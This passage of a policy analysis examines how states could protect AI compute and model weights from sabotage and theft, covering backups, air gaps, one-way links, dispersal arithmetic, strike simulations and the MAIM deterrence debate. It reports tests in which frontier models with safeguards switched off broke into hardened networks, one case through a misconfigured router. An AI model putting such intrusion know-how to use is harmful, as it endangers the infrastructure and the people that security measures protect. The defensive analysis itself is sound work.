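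Engineers can look for such errors by repeating a random sample of steps on separate machines and comparing the results. A 100-day run with 5-second steps has about 1.7 million steps. If a saboteur corrupts one step in a thousand and engineers repeat 1% of all steps, they should find about 17 corrupted steps, using 1% more compute. This works only if the chips give exactly repeatable results and the checking machines do not have the same fault.

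Old checkpoints matter too, because the newest ones may already contain the damage. When a cyberattack shut down state services in Nevada in August 2025, the attacker had been inside the state's systems since May (The Nevada Independent's *Nevada didn't pay ransom in statewide cyberattack, spent $1.5M on response*), so any backup from those three months could have contained the intruder's tools. Nevada needed 28 days to restore everything. An AI program that kept only last week's checkpoints might have no clean one to return to. If it did have one, restoring it would still lose all the training done since the sabotage began.

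#### Better hackers

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, estimated in its May 2026 post *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* that the length of hacking tasks that models can complete had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Its previous estimate had been eight months, and the two newest models were well ahead of both trends. One of them, Claude Mythos Preview, was the first to complete a simulated attack on industrial control equipment, the kind that runs a data center's power and cooling. It succeeded in three of ten attempts on a small, undefended network.

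AISI then built a harder test, a company network with strong security and no deliberate way in. Two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, broke into it in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did (AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026)). A break-in typically took less than two days and a few hundred dollars' worth of computing. The network had no human defenders, and AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* quotes a British cybersecurity official cautioning that the test does not show a model could evade a capable security team.

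Testing the models without safeguards makes the results more relevant to sabotage, since a government attacking a rival would probably not use a model that refuses to hack. A leading power would also have the best hacking models first. The test does not show whether a model can cross an air gap, because the models started out connected to the network. But Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that a wrongly configured router let the models reach protected servers without first breaking into the outer machines. Such mistakes are a good reason to separate networks physically instead of relying on settings.

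#### One-way links

A site with no network connection is awkward to use, so engineers sometimes add a one-way link, called a data diode. A transmitter on one side sends light down a fibre to a receiver on the other. The receiving side has no transmitter, so no software can send anything back over the link. Since the link can't carry a request to resend lost data, the sender adds extra data that the receiver can use to reconstruct it.

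A link that carries data only outward protects against sabotage, because the site can send logs and checkpoints to a distant vault but hackers can't use the link to send in commands. However, a thief who gets inside could use it to send out the weights. An inward-only link lets researchers deliver code and data without letting the weights out, but it can also let in sabotaged code.

### Survival against secrecy

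Suppose an attack has a 30% chance of destroying any one copy of the weights, and thieves have a 2% chance of stealing it. If the copies are independent, the two risks change with the number of copies as follows.

| Copies | Chance of losing them all | Chance that thieves get at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 2% |
| 3 | 2.7% | 6% |
| 5 | 0.2% | 10% |
| 20 | Almost zero | 33% |

After about five copies, each new one adds almost nothing to survival but still adds to the risk of theft.

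Encryption mostly solves this for copies in storage, because a thief also needs the key. The state can split the key among five people so that any three can rebuild it. If each has a 10% chance of losing their part and a 10% chance of letting a thief get it, the chance that the state loses the key is under 1%, and so is the chance that thieves get it. Encryption helps less at sites that run the model, because the chips must decrypt the weights to use them. A state that runs its model at twenty sites still faces roughly the 33% risk in the table.

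Theft may hurt a trailing power less than it would hurt the leader, because the leader already has better models. But the leader could study the stolen model for weaknesses and work out some of the methods behind it. The conflict between keeping backups and preventing theft disappears for models whose weights a developer has published, as Chinese companies often do, because anyone who has downloaded them holds a backup.

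#### RAND's security levels

RAND introduced a scale of five security levels in 2024. A site at level 1 can stop amateurs, one at level 3 can stop criminal groups and many insiders, and one at level 5 could plausibly stop the top-priority operations of the most capable states. Thiergart (2025), co-leader of an industry task force on level 5, guessed in a May 2025 talk titled *Security* that most leading labs were between levels 2 and 3.

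The task force has since drafted a standard for level 5, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), which assumes an attacker with 1,000 skilled people, several years and up to $1 billion. It would keep the weights in enclaves inside an air-gapped network, with each enclave in a single facility and hardware that limits how fast data can leave. At a limit of 1 megabit per second, for example, stealing a one-terabyte model would take three months, but the link could still carry about 20,000 words of answers a second.

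The limit also slows the owner's own transfers. Sending out a 12 TB checkpoint at that speed would take three years, so backups would have to leave on encrypted disks. The ten-site DiLoCo run described earlier needs about 14,000 times as much bandwidth. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that training across distant sites may be infeasible under their rules, and suggest that sites might exchange updates once a day on physical disks. At 5 seconds per step, sites would run about 17,000 steps between exchanges, while the original DiLoCo experiments went no higher than 2,000. A state that adopted the full standard to prevent theft might have to keep each large training run at one site, where a single attack could stop it.

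RAND's August 2026 design for secure inference data centers, which run only already trained models, also relies on one-way links and on mathematical proofs that critical components behave as specified. In *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers* (2026), slides on a similar problem, Comer and Young propose fixed software and no networking, and would also have users accept delays, interruptions and very few people on site. A state that fears sabotage could accept most of these constraints, but not frequent interruptions at the sites it needs in a crisis.

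Thiergart thinks that the strict separation of information usual in secret government programs would reduce AI companies' productivity too much. It also makes knowledge easier to lose, since a method known only to the three people who need it disappears if all three are lost.

### Chips in a warehouse

A state can also store spare chips, switched off. Hackers can't reach them, and they are fairly easy to hide because they need no power or cooling. But they lose value as newer chips appear. If the price of computing falls by 30% a year, a $1 billion reserve would cost $490 million to replace after two years.

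A state under export controls may not be able to buy replacement chips at any price, so the main drawback of keeping spares is the computing they would otherwise do. Suppose the state stores 100,000 of its 1 million H100-equivalents in a warehouse that no attacker finds. It gives up 1.2 million H100-equivalent-months of computing a year. If those chips would otherwise have been at a site with a 75% chance of surviving an attack, storing them saves 25,000 chips on average when an attack comes. If replacements take 30 months, that saves 750,000 H100-equivalent-months, so the reserve loses more computing than it saves even if an attack is certain within the year. If the chips would otherwise have been at an exposed site with a 19% chance of survival, storing them saves 81,000 chips on average, or 2.4 million H100-equivalent-months. The reserve then saves more computing than it loses if the chance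 of an attack is above about 50% a year.

These figures make storing chips in a warehouse look better than it is, because computing now is worth more than the same amount later. If the state's total stock grew 2.5-fold a year, the reserve would shrink from 10% of that stock to 1.6% in two years. The state would also have to keep a spare hall ready for the chips.

It is usually better to keep the reserve running work that can wait, such as small experiments, and reassign it after an attack. A small store of disconnected chips still makes sense in case a flaw disables every connected chip at once. Ten thousand H100-equivalents would take up 1% of the state's computing and could run about 140 copies of a model that needs 70 per copy.

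### What a backup restores

A finished model is the fastest to restore. Its weights load in minutes, though engineers may need days to check the machines for tampering. If 19% of 1 million H100-equivalents survive, they can still run about 2,700 copies of the model.

A training run depends much more on how many chips survive an attack. Suppose the attack comes on day 60 of a 100-day run that uses all of a state's compute. The table shows how long the state then needs to finish, assuming the surviving chips can train together without losing efficiency.

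| Compute left | With the latest checkpoint | Starting again | Starting again with year-old methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 53 days | 133 days | 400 days |
| 19% | 211 days | 526 days | About 1,600 days |

The checkpoint and the code save a great deal of time, but neither replaces missing chips. With 19% of its compute left, the state needs seven months to finish a run that had 40 days to go. It might do better to abandon the run and use the remaining chips for the models it has already finished.

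## How much delay an attack causes, and what protection costs

Backups limit what an attack destroys, but a state deciding how much to spend on protection also needs to know how long an attack would delay it. In a 2026 simulation of strikes on American and Chinese compute, the delay was roughly one to five years. Protection also slows research, because chips are less productive when they are scattered or hidden. The delay from protection can therefore be compared with the delay from an attack in months of progress.

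### Simulating the strikes

The simulation sets the amount of effective compute required to reach each milestone, such as superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best people at almost every mental task. Effective compute is the number of calculations multiplied by the efficiency of the software, so a new method that needs half the calculations for the same result doubles effective compute. The attacker tries to keep the defender below the required amount for as long as possible.

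The first input is a forecast of the world's AI compute. The second is each country's share of that compute and how the share is spread across sites, extrapolated from Epoch AI's lists of data centers. China's share falls from about 14% at the start to 9% by the time of the attack, assuming Washington has partly closed the routes by which China imports, smuggles and rents chips. The third input is the AI Futures Project's model of software progress, in which more compute for experiments yields better methods and AI systems gradually take over the research. Each simulated attack removes compute from the forecast, and the delay is how much later the milestone arrives.

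| Attack | What it destroys | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Data centers | 50–90% of a country's compute, once | Little delay, because new chips soon replace the losses |
| Chip factories | The plants of TSMC and SMIC, China's largest chipmaker | Peak delay nearly ten times as long, but it fades as the milestone nears |
| Both together | Existing compute and the supply of new chips | About the same peak, but it fades more slowly |
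| Continuous | Both, then 90% of the new compute every month | The longest delays |

No attack in the last year before superintelligence delayed it by more than three years. Earlier attacks do more harm, since most of the chips the defender will need do not exist yet. But that is also when governments have the least evidence that AI is dangerous enough to justify bombing another country.

A comment under the forum post *How slower does takeoff go with 10 less compute* reports a similar exercise with the same software model. In that exercise, cutting the leading company's present and future compute by 90% and also attacking the chip supply delayed superintelligence by about 7.5 years. The delay fell to six months when the attack came just before training would have finished.

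### Why a single strike fades

Suppose a country's compute grows 2.5-fold a year, as worldwide chip sales have, and an attack destroys 90% of it. If new chips keep arriving on the original schedule, the country returns to its pre-attack total in a little over eight months. Two years after the attack, it has 5.35 times its original compute, compared with 6.25 times without the attack, which puts it about two months behind.

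The government can also hand the surviving chips to its best project. In the simulation, the leading company gets 90% of the surviving compute and of everything built later, and it stops serving customers, who had been using 37% of its compute. This nearly cancels the delay from a combined attack on data centers and factories. After an attack on factories alone, the leading project could end up with more compute than it would otherwise have had.

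A rough calculation shows why. If the leading company owned a fifth of the country's compute and spent 63% of that on research, its research used 12.6% of the national total. If an attack then destroyed 86% of the country's compute, and the state pooled the rest and spent nine-tenths of it on research, that research would also use 12.6% of the original total. A state that had merged its projects before the attack could not offset its losses this way.

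*Against racing to AGI* (2025) also concludes that sabotage would slow AI rather than stop it permanently, because better algorithms, accumulating hardware and distributed training will eventually make it possible to surpass today's frontier without big data centers. By then, though, an unattacked rival would have advanced the frontier too.

### Building under fire

The short delays depend on the defender continuing to build at full speed. Investors and insurers may not want to pay for a billion-dollar building that has just become a target, and the simulation's write-up acknowledges that a government might have to replace them. Even in peacetime, according to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, investors facing uncertain returns prefer to build in steps and check the results of each. They would presumably be more cautious after a bombing.

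Replacement takes time even when money is available. Epoch AI estimates that buying tens of thousands of chips takes about half a year, building a data center takes one to two years, and building a very large one takes up to three. Significantly upgrading a chip factory takes about two years and building a new one takes four to five, so attacks on factories cause longer delays. A determined government could shorten some of these times. xAI finished the first Colossus data center in 122 days, when a project of that size usually took up to two years.

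Construction is more likely to stay on schedule after a single raid than during a war. Even Amazon had not restored two of its damaged Gulf locations after six months. The simulation's continuous-attack scenario is therefore the better guide to a long war, although an attacker would have to keep finding and hitting new sites inside a nuclear-armed country.

### How much software progress depends on chips

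The second big assumption is that software keeps improving quickly on whatever compute survives. The December 2025 update to the model behind this assumption, *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), forecasts the full automation of coding three to five years later than the previous model did, largely because it predicts that AI will speed up research less before that point. Slower software progress would make the lost compute matter for longer.

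*How slower does takeoff go* estimates how much an AI company's progress would slow if its research compute suddenly fell tenfold and stayed there, compared with compute held constant at the old level. The company keeps its best model, so its capability does not drop. But it runs fewer experiments and fewer AI researchers, and each month of training adds less. The median estimate is a slowdown of about sixfold, with an 80% range of 3.5 to 8, so progress that would have taken one year on the old compute would take about six.

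The slowdown is less than tenfold because the company has discovered more software improvements by the time it reaches any given level of capability, and these partly make up for the missing chips. The reasoning can be written as a formula for N, the factor by which progress slows:

N = k^((ε + β) / (1 + β))

Here k is the factor by which compute falls, ε measures how strongly research effort depends on compute for experiments, and β measures how quickly further software improvements get harder to find. N equals k^ε, the factor by which research effort falls, if improvements don't get harder to find, and approaches k if they get harder very quickly. A sixfold slowdown from a tenfold cut implies an exponent on k of about 0.78, so halving compute would slow progress by a factor of about 1.7.

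*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) assumes that there will be no rapid run of software improvements and that only compute for experiments limits the discovery of better methods. It measures capability by time horizon, the length of software task, in skilled human working time, that an AI has a 50% chance of completing. In its model, halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of the time horizon.

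When this is applied to OpenAI's own projections, in which its compute growth slows after about 2028, AI that can do month-long tasks with 50% reliability arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. The forecast includes no attacks, so an ordinary slowdown in construction could cause a longer delay than most of the simulated strikes.

The evidence does not settle which view is right. Whitfill and colleagues checked their theory on two families of models. Within each family, the training methods were the same but the amount of compute varied, and capability rose with compute at a roughly constant rate. They do not call this decisive, because the gains levelled off somewhat for the largest models. According to Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, the underlying question is whether the most important new methods can be found on small models.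 If those methods show their value only at large scale, a state that has lost its big campuses will also discover fewer new methods.

### When the defender is behind

Most of the reasons to expect a short delay are weaker for a trailing power. Suppose export controls limit the growth of its compute to 30% a year, an invented figure. If an attack destroys 90% of its compute, it needs 29 months to get back to its old total, about the same as the 30 months assumed earlier for replacing lost chips. Two years after the attack, it still has less compute than it started with and is almost three years behind its plan.

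| | Compute grows 2.5-fold a year | Compute grows 30% a year |
|---|---|---|
| Time to regain the old total | 8 months | 29 months |
| How far behind its plan after two years | 2 months | 35 months |

China's supply of new chips is also easier to cut. About half of the compute inside China came from Chinese chipmakers, so an attack on their factories would stop that source, and the United States already restricts China's access to foreign chips. Epoch AI's estimate of four to five years to build a new factory assumes that the builder can order the best machines, which China can't. The United States would have much less reason to bomb TSMC, which supplies American companies, but losing TSMC would also leave China fewer chips to smuggle.

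A trailing power has less compute, usually at fewer sites, so an attacker needs fewer weapons. The simulation's author thinks that even an American attack on China would be extremely difficult, with dozens of targets, and that a Chinese attack on the United States would be almost infeasible. China would have to hit many more sites with forces less able to reach them, and it would lose access to smuggled chips.

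Dispersal and requisition help China use what survives an attack, but they do little to bring in more chips. For a state under export controls, the length of the delay depends on how fast it can get more chips.

### The price of protection in months

Protection often costs little money but takes a lot of time. Carnegie Endowment (2026) calculates that a one-year delay costs an American data center more than a doubling of electricity prices would, and about three times as much as moderate tariffs on its servers. Chips and other computing equipment make up most of the investment, and they earn nothing during the delay.

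A simple formula converts lost compute into lost time. If training compute grows by a factor of g each year, and a protective measure makes it k times less effective, the state reaches any given level later by:

time penalty in years = ln(k) / ln(g)

Growth makes up the loss after a time t = ln(k) / ln(g), when g raised to the power t equals k. In Whitfill and colleagues' model, this is the whole delay, including the delay to software, because experiments shrink along with training and software falls behind by the same number of months.

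The result depends heavily on g. The compute used to train the largest models has recently grown about fivefold a year, according to Epoch AI. But Epoch's article on lead times estimates that OpenAI's total stock of compute grew only 2.2-fold a year. Training compute can grow faster than the total stock only by taking a larger share of it, which can't continue indefinitely, so the slower rate is safer for plans that run over several years.

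| Compute becomes less effective by a factor of | Growth of 5× a year | Growth of 2.2× a year | Growth of 1.3× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | 0.4 months | 0.7 months | 2 months |
| 1.5 | 3 months | 6 months | 19 months |
| 3 | 8 months | 17 months | 50 months |
| 6 | 13 months | 27 months | 82 months |

Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* equates the tenfold American lead in compute with a lead of one to two years. The formula gives 17 months at fivefold annual growth, which is within that range, and 35 months at 2.2-fold, which is above it.

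This formula measures how far a trailing power falls behind its own plan if it uses its own growth rate, and how much further it falls behind the leader if it uses the leader's, which determines how long ago the leader had the same effective compute. The comparisons below use the leader's growth rate, since a state in a race cares most about the gap. If compute stops growing, the formula doesn't work, and the sixfold slowdown from a tenfold cut is a better guide.

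### Four ways to arrange a million chips

Take a state with 1 million H100-equivalents that can arrange them in one of four ways:

- Two campuses on the surface, with 500,000 each.
- Twenty surface sites with 50,000 each, linked so that they can train one model together.
- Two surface campuses with 400,000 each, and the remaining fifth in ten underground sites of 20,000.
- 10,000 hidden sites with 100 each, small enough to run on ordinary air conditioning.

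The attacker can make ten strikes. Each is enough to destroy a surface site but has a 20% chance of destroying the chips at a buried one. The attacker strikes the largest sites first. It starts out knowing the location of every site except the hidden ones, but finds ten of those.

| Arrangement | Compute that survives | Worth to a single training run | Time penalty at 5× growth | Time penalty at 2.2× growth |
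|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two campuses | 0 | 0 | None | None |
| Twenty sites, wide fibre | 500,000 | 476,000 | 0.4 months | 0.7 months |
| Twenty sites, DiLoCo | 500,000 | 310,000 | 4 months | 9 months |
| A buried fifth | 168,000 | 112,000 | Up to 1.7 months | Up to 3.4 months |
| 10,000 hidden sites | 999,000 | 167,000 | 13 months | 27 months |

The third column divides the surviving chips by the loss from training at a distance. The state with hidden sites keeps nearly all its chips but can do less training than the state that lost half of its linked sites. It can do more only if the attacker can destroy at least 17 of the twenty linked sites. For running finished models, the second column is the relevant one, and the hidden sites do best by far.

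The penalty for hidden sites could well be larger than 13 months. In Rahman's model, a run of 10^26 operations on nodes of 16 H100s needs 4,706 nodes and $3.8 billion of hardware. The model's efficiency factors imply that this run uses about 12 times as much computing as a well-proportioned run at one site, mainly because the nodes have little memory. At fivefold annual growth, that would mean a penalty of 19 months. The table uses Epoch AI's sixfold estimate because sites with 100 chips have more memory.

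Burying a fifth of the chips does poorly here partly because the other 800,000 sit on two campuses. If the attacker knows where the shafts are and has the right bomb, so that the chance of destroying a buried site rises to 60%, only about 104,000 H100-equivalents survive. The time penalty is calculated as if the underground chips can't join the main training run, which leaves it four-fifths of the compute. If those chips run experiments that would have run separately anyway, the penalty is close to zero.

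Burial is worth its cost against a larger attack. Suppose the state has twenty linked sites and buries four of them. Ten strikes would destroy half the compute with or without burial, because the attacker can hit ten of the sixteen surface sites. Twenty strikes would destroy all of it if no sites were buried, but with four buried the state would keep about 160,000 H100-equivalents.

Much of this rests on guesses, and the most influential ones concern the attacker.

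| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of frontier training compute | 5× a year | Estimated from past models |
| Growth of one company's compute | 2.2× a year | Estimated from OpenAI's spending |
| Loss with eight sites using DiLoCo | 1.5× | Derived from tests on small models |
| Loss with twenty or 10,000 sites using DiLoCo | 1.8× or 6× | Extrapolated from the same tests |
| Loss with wide fibre | 5% | Calculated for a network nobody has built |
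| Chance that a strike destroys a buried site | 20% or 60% | Guess |
| Number of strikes | Ten | Guess |
| Time to replace lost chips | 30 or 12 months | Guess, guided by lead times |

### The break-even probability

A state pays the time penalty whether or not anyone attacks, and gets the benefit only if someone does. Let m be the time penalty in months, R the number of months needed to replace lost chips, and s the share of compute that survives because of the protection. With two exposed campuses the state loses everything and stands still for R months. With protection it works at a fraction s of its normal speed during that time, which saves s × R months. Protection is worth its price if the chance of an attack exceeds:

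p = m / (s × R)

For twenty sites linked by wide fibre, m is 0.4 months and s is one half. A state that needs 30 months to replace its chips would save 15 months if attacked, so protection is worthwhile when the chance of an attack over the chips' whole life is above about 2.4%. If the chips last five years, that is about half a per cent a year.

The table compares a state under export controls (R = 30 months) with one that can order new chips freely (R = 12 months).

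| Arrangement | Export controls, 5× growth | Export controls, 2.2× growth | Free to buy chips, 5× growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twenty sites, wide fibre | 2.4% | 5% | 6% |
| Twenty sites, DiLoCo | 29% | 60% | 73% |
| A buried fifth | 33% | 67% | 83% |
| 10,000 hidden sites | 45% | 91% | Never worthwhile |

Spreading compute across a few dozen large sites on dedicated fibre is worthwhile at a lower probability of attack than any other arrangement. A trailing power that sees even a small chance of attack should choose it over two campuses. Using DiLoCo every day, rather than only when the cables are cut, makes the penalty ten times larger.

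The cost of scattering a campus raises the threshold more for a state that can buy chips. Duplicate transformers, guards and technicians for the scattered sites cost almost 2% of the price of a campus, enough to pay for a little over a month of the campus's work. Counting that lost month raises such a state's threshold from 6% to about 26%. A state that can't buy more chips gives up no computing when it spends the money on substations, so its threshold stays near 2.4%. The leading power therefore has much less reason to scatter its campuses than its rival.

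The threshold for burying a fifth of the compute falls steeply if the buried chips do useful experiments from the start, because the time penalty nearly disappears. The threshold then depends mainly on the extra construction cost. Based on that cost, the threshold for burying a whole campus was between 4% and 21%.

Hidden sites are hard to justify for training even if war is likely. They save time over twenty sites on wide fibre only if the chance of an attack is above about 87%. The 13 months apply only to a large shared training run, however. A state that hides a small part of its compute to keep finished models running loses at most the training those chips would have done. If it hides a twentieth of its compute, the delay is less than two weeks at fivefold growth.

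A long war lowers all these thresholds. If the attacker keeps striking, replacing lost chips takes as long as the war lasts, and every surviving chip is worth more. But an attacker who has twenty missiles instead of ten, or who exploits a software flaw common to every site, could reduce s to zero for the linked sites. The state would then have accepted the time penalty without any benefit.

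## Whether protected compute makes attack less likely

The break-even calculations assume a fixed chance of attack, but protecting compute may change that chance. A rival has less to gain from striking chips that would mostly survive. But it may also see tunnels and hidden halls as preparation for a race it must not lose, and attack before the builders finish. Supporters of MAIM, a proposal for states to deter bids for AI dominance by threatening sabotage, think heavy protection makes conflict more likely, while several RAND analysts think it makes conflict less likely.

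### Why MAIM's authors want data centers to stay vulnerable

Hendrycks and colleagues start from the premise that AI projects are easy to sabotage. A frontier project depends on enormous buildings, and on networks and staff that foreign agents can reach. Because rivals could wreck such a project, a state has less reason to bid for dominance. Political scientists call this deterrence by denial, because the threat is that the plan will fail. Deterrence by punishment instead threatens retaliation, such as a nuclear strike, whose harm would outweigh the gains even if the plan succeeded.

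Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that a state can escape sabotage by burying its data centers. They expect construction to take three to five times as long as on the surface, and they point out that hackers and insiders could still get in. Their estimate is longer than the builders' estimates discussed earlier, partly because they have in mind the world's largest supercomputer. It is more likely to be right for a gigawatt campus than for a 100 MW site beside a fjord.

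Hendrycks and colleagues also think fortifying data centers is unwise. In the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defenses so that each stayed vulnerable to the other's retaliation. States could similarly agree not to fortify AI projects and allow inspections. Hendrycks and colleagues would also put large data centers in remote places, so that an attack would not kill people in a nearby city.

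Vulnerability is supposed to calm both sides because a state that can stop a rival's project next year has no need to stop it today. If the project moves out of reach, the state is left with only broader threats or war. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics, suggests that Russia, which has a weak AI program, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' development or stealing their models. Hendrycks and Khoja would treat a state's decision to harden its program and refuse to negotiate as "ample confirmation" of its belligerent intentions.

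Delaney, a researcher at the think tank IAPS, applies the same reasoning to computer security in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* (ASI is artificial superintelligence). He suggests that people who favor MAIM should oppose security level 5, the top of RAND's scale, because weaker security lets rivals watch each other's projects and stop them by hacking, which leaves them less need for missiles. For people who would rather see the United States race, he recommends hardening data centers early and investing in distributed training.

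### The case for compute that can survive

Mazarr, who writes for RAND, argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that MAIM inverts the logic of the Cold War. In his account, the superpowers kept the peace because neither could escape retaliation by destroying the other's nuclear forces in a first strike. He wants the United States to hide, disperse and harden parts of its AI infrastructure, and to formally promise not to attack China's AI progress. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy*, also want a more resilient American AI industry, which they present as a way to avoid disaster rather than to win the race.

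Resilience could prevent a war that starts by mistake. If Beijing believed that one raid would end its AI program, it might take an unexplained power failure at Horinger for the start of an attack and hit back at once. If it expected three-quarters of its compute to survive a raid, it could spend a week finding out what happened.

Before these proposals, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) argued against MAIM in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, saying that neither country could hit the other's hundreds of AI-related targets without nuclear weapons. They warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", since nobody would know when a rival's progress had become dangerous enough to attack. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that these dangers come from the race to superintelligence itself, and that MAIM would reduce them through inspections and a clear order of escalation.

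The two sides also expect AI to develop differently. Mazarr thinks superintelligence will arrive in many small steps and unevenly across fields, so that no single moment offers lasting dominance. In that case, a rival would rarely have a good reason to attack, and protected compute need not alarm it much. Hendrycks and Khoja expect that AI systems doing AI research autonomously could turn a lead of a few months into an overwhelming one. If so, the decisive research could continue in a protected data center after an attack.

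RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* models the race between the United States and China as a game, which in its simplest version is a prisoner's dilemma played once. Both countries would grow fastest if they cooperated, but each does better by sabotaging the other, whatever the other does, so both choose sabotage. Protecting compute could change that result by making sabotage too ineffective to be worthwhile.

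Sabotage may achieve too little even without further protection of compute. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) argues that attacks would probably delay a project without stopping it. It notes that even Stuxnet probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. In two tabletop exercises, players regularly sabotaged each other's AI projects, slowing but never halting them, though MIRI cautions that the sample is small.

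This weakens MAIM, but it also points to a risk of hardening. Protection that defeats limited sabotage could push a determined rival to threaten something else, such as power grids or military bases. MIRI considers such threats of punishment far more dangerous than threats to make the project fail.

### Why data centers are not missile silos

In nuclear deterrence, each side protects its missiles so that they can retaliate, and leaves its cities exposed so that retaliation would hurt. The ABM Treaty followed this logic by banning nationwide missile defences but allowing a limited defence of one field of missile silos. Mazarr treats data centers like silos, which should survive, while Hendrycks and colleagues treat them more like cities, which should stay exposed.

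The comparison with silos is weak for compute that trains new models. A surviving missile does nothing until someone launches it, but surviving chips would still be used for the program the rival feared. If Washington bombed China's data centers to prevent a dangerous model, China could still train it on the surviving chips, only later. Those chips would make the attack less useful, but they wouldn't punish the attacker. China's ability to do that comes from its nuclear and conventional forces, which don't depend on the data centers in Horinger.

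Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, list seven features that made nuclear deterrence reliable, including clear red lines, visible attacks and forces that survive to retaliate. They find each one missing or doubtful in MAIM. They add that a state could frustrate saboteurs by burying or concealing its data centers or by spreading out its training. They sketch an alternative in which the United States commits to massive retaliation, hardens its AI program and keeps rivals guessing about its progress. They call this alternative risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM without agreed red lines.

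Hendrycks and Khoja respond to the objection that MAIM lacks a second strike by arguing that it does not depend on retaliation. States would disrupt a threatening project before it succeeded, so they would not need forces that survive a first strike, or even to know who had carried out an attack. This answers the objection, but sabotage may still fail against hidden or hardened sites.

Compute that runs finished models is closer to a missile silo, because it could help a country respond to an attack. The small underground sites described earlier could keep cyber defence and military planning working afterwards. They would add little to training the next large model, but outsiders would find it hard to confirm what the chips were doing, since the same hardware can run experiments.

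### When a rival would strike

A calculation with invented numbers shows when protection discourages an attack and when it invites one. Suppose a rival rates the harm from the war that a strike would start at 100 points, and the harm from losing the AI race at 400. It expects a 40% chance of losing if it does nothing. A strike stops the other side's program 80% of the time if the sites are exposed and 40% of the time if they are hardened.

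The rival can strike now, or wait and strike only if evidence shows that the program is about to succeed. If it strikes exposed sites now, its expected loss is 100 from the war plus 0.4 × 0.2 × 400 = 32 from the chance that the program succeeds anyway, or 132 in total. If it waits, its expected loss is 0.4 × (100 + 0.2 × 400) = 72, because it fights only if the program is about to succeed. If clear evidence never appears, the rival never strikes, and its expected loss is 0.4 × 400 = 160.

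| Sites | Strike now | Wait, with clear evidence later | Wait, with no clear evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed throughout | 132 | 72 | 160 |
| Already hardened | 196 | 136 | 160 |
| Exposed now, hardened by the time evidence comes | 132 | 136 | 160 |

If the rival expects clear evidence, it waits when the sites are exposed, as MAIM's proponents hope, and also when they are already hardened. It strikes while the sites are being hardened, because it expects to lose its best chance by waiting. If it expects no clear evidence, it strikes exposed sites and leaves hardened ones alone, which supports Mazarr.

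The gap between 132 and 136 is small, and different numbers would reverse it. But the pressure to attack before builders finish is real, as Donald Trump's threat against the unfinished site at Pickaxe Mountain suggests. No attack had followed by September.

Starting early reduces this danger. If the rival sees only a 20% chance of losing the race, its expected loss is 116 points if it strikes now and 68 if it waits, even though the sites will be harder to destroy later. A trailing power is therefore safer building underground sites while it is well behind than when it is about to catch up.

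The calculation also shows that remote sites could make an attack more likely by making it less deadly. Without clear evidence, the rival strikes exposed sites if it sees more than a 31% chance of losing the race. If remote sites make war half as bad for the rival, because fewer civilians die and the victim has less reason to escalate, the threshold falls to about 16%.

### What a rival can see

Hiding sites makes them harder to strike, but if the rival discovers one, it may suspect that there are more. Suppose the discovery raises its estimate of losing the race from 40% to 70%. Without clear evidence, a strike with only a 40% chance of stopping the sites then has an expected loss of 268 points, compared with 280 for doing nothing. The rival might therefore strike sites that it would otherwise have left alone.

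MAIM depends on states having good evidence about their rivals' AI work, and its supporters expect threats to help produce that evidence. A state could threaten sabotage unless its rival allowed inspections. MIRI calls this circular, because the state would need inspections to know when to carry out the threat. MIRI also thinks that AI research by autonomous systems could accelerate too quickly for rivals to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that, in most projections, reaching superintelligence this way takes months to years.

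MIRI would draw red lines earlier, for example at the making of advanced chips or the concentration of compute in data centers, which outsiders can monitor more easily. If states agreed on such limits, dispersal would be harder to explain as a precaution, because spreading chips over many small sites could look like an attempt to stay below the limit.

Inspections also create a risk for a state that fears sabotage. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, draws on research into why arms control is rare: the access that shows whether a state is complying can also show where it is vulnerable. An inspector checking the size of a training run might ask for chip inventories, network layouts and usage records, which could also help a saboteur identify the most important sites and the bottlenecks.

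Daley describes a cycle that can arise when a state restricts inspectors' access for fear of spying. The inspectors become less sure that the state is complying, and their government demands more access. In 1963 Moscow offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a complete ban on nuclear tests, and Washington wanted seven. The treaty signed that year did not ban underground tests, which most needed inspection.

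A trailing power may gain more from openness than the leader does. Daley points out that a state that fears falling behind values advance warning of a rival's training runs, while a leader that expects to stay ahead has little reason to give up surprise.

Hardening could make inspections easier to accept. A state whose data halls can withstand an attack loses less by revealing where they are, and inspectors can count the chips in a declared tunnel. Declaring a hidden site, however, removes its protection. The designers of the MX missile shelters faced the same conflict between concealment and verification when they added inspection ports.

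Delaney thinks verification will largely determine whether a MAIM regime could last for years. He puts the chance that such a regime emerges at only about 25%, the product of three personal estimates: 70% that China would expect American superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless, 60% that it would then sabotage American projects, and 60% that Washington would back down. A planner should not assume that either country already thinks in these terms.

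### The least provocative measures

The table ranks the main forms of protection from least to most provocative. This is a judgment based on how much each would hide and how well it would protect the next large training run from a rival.

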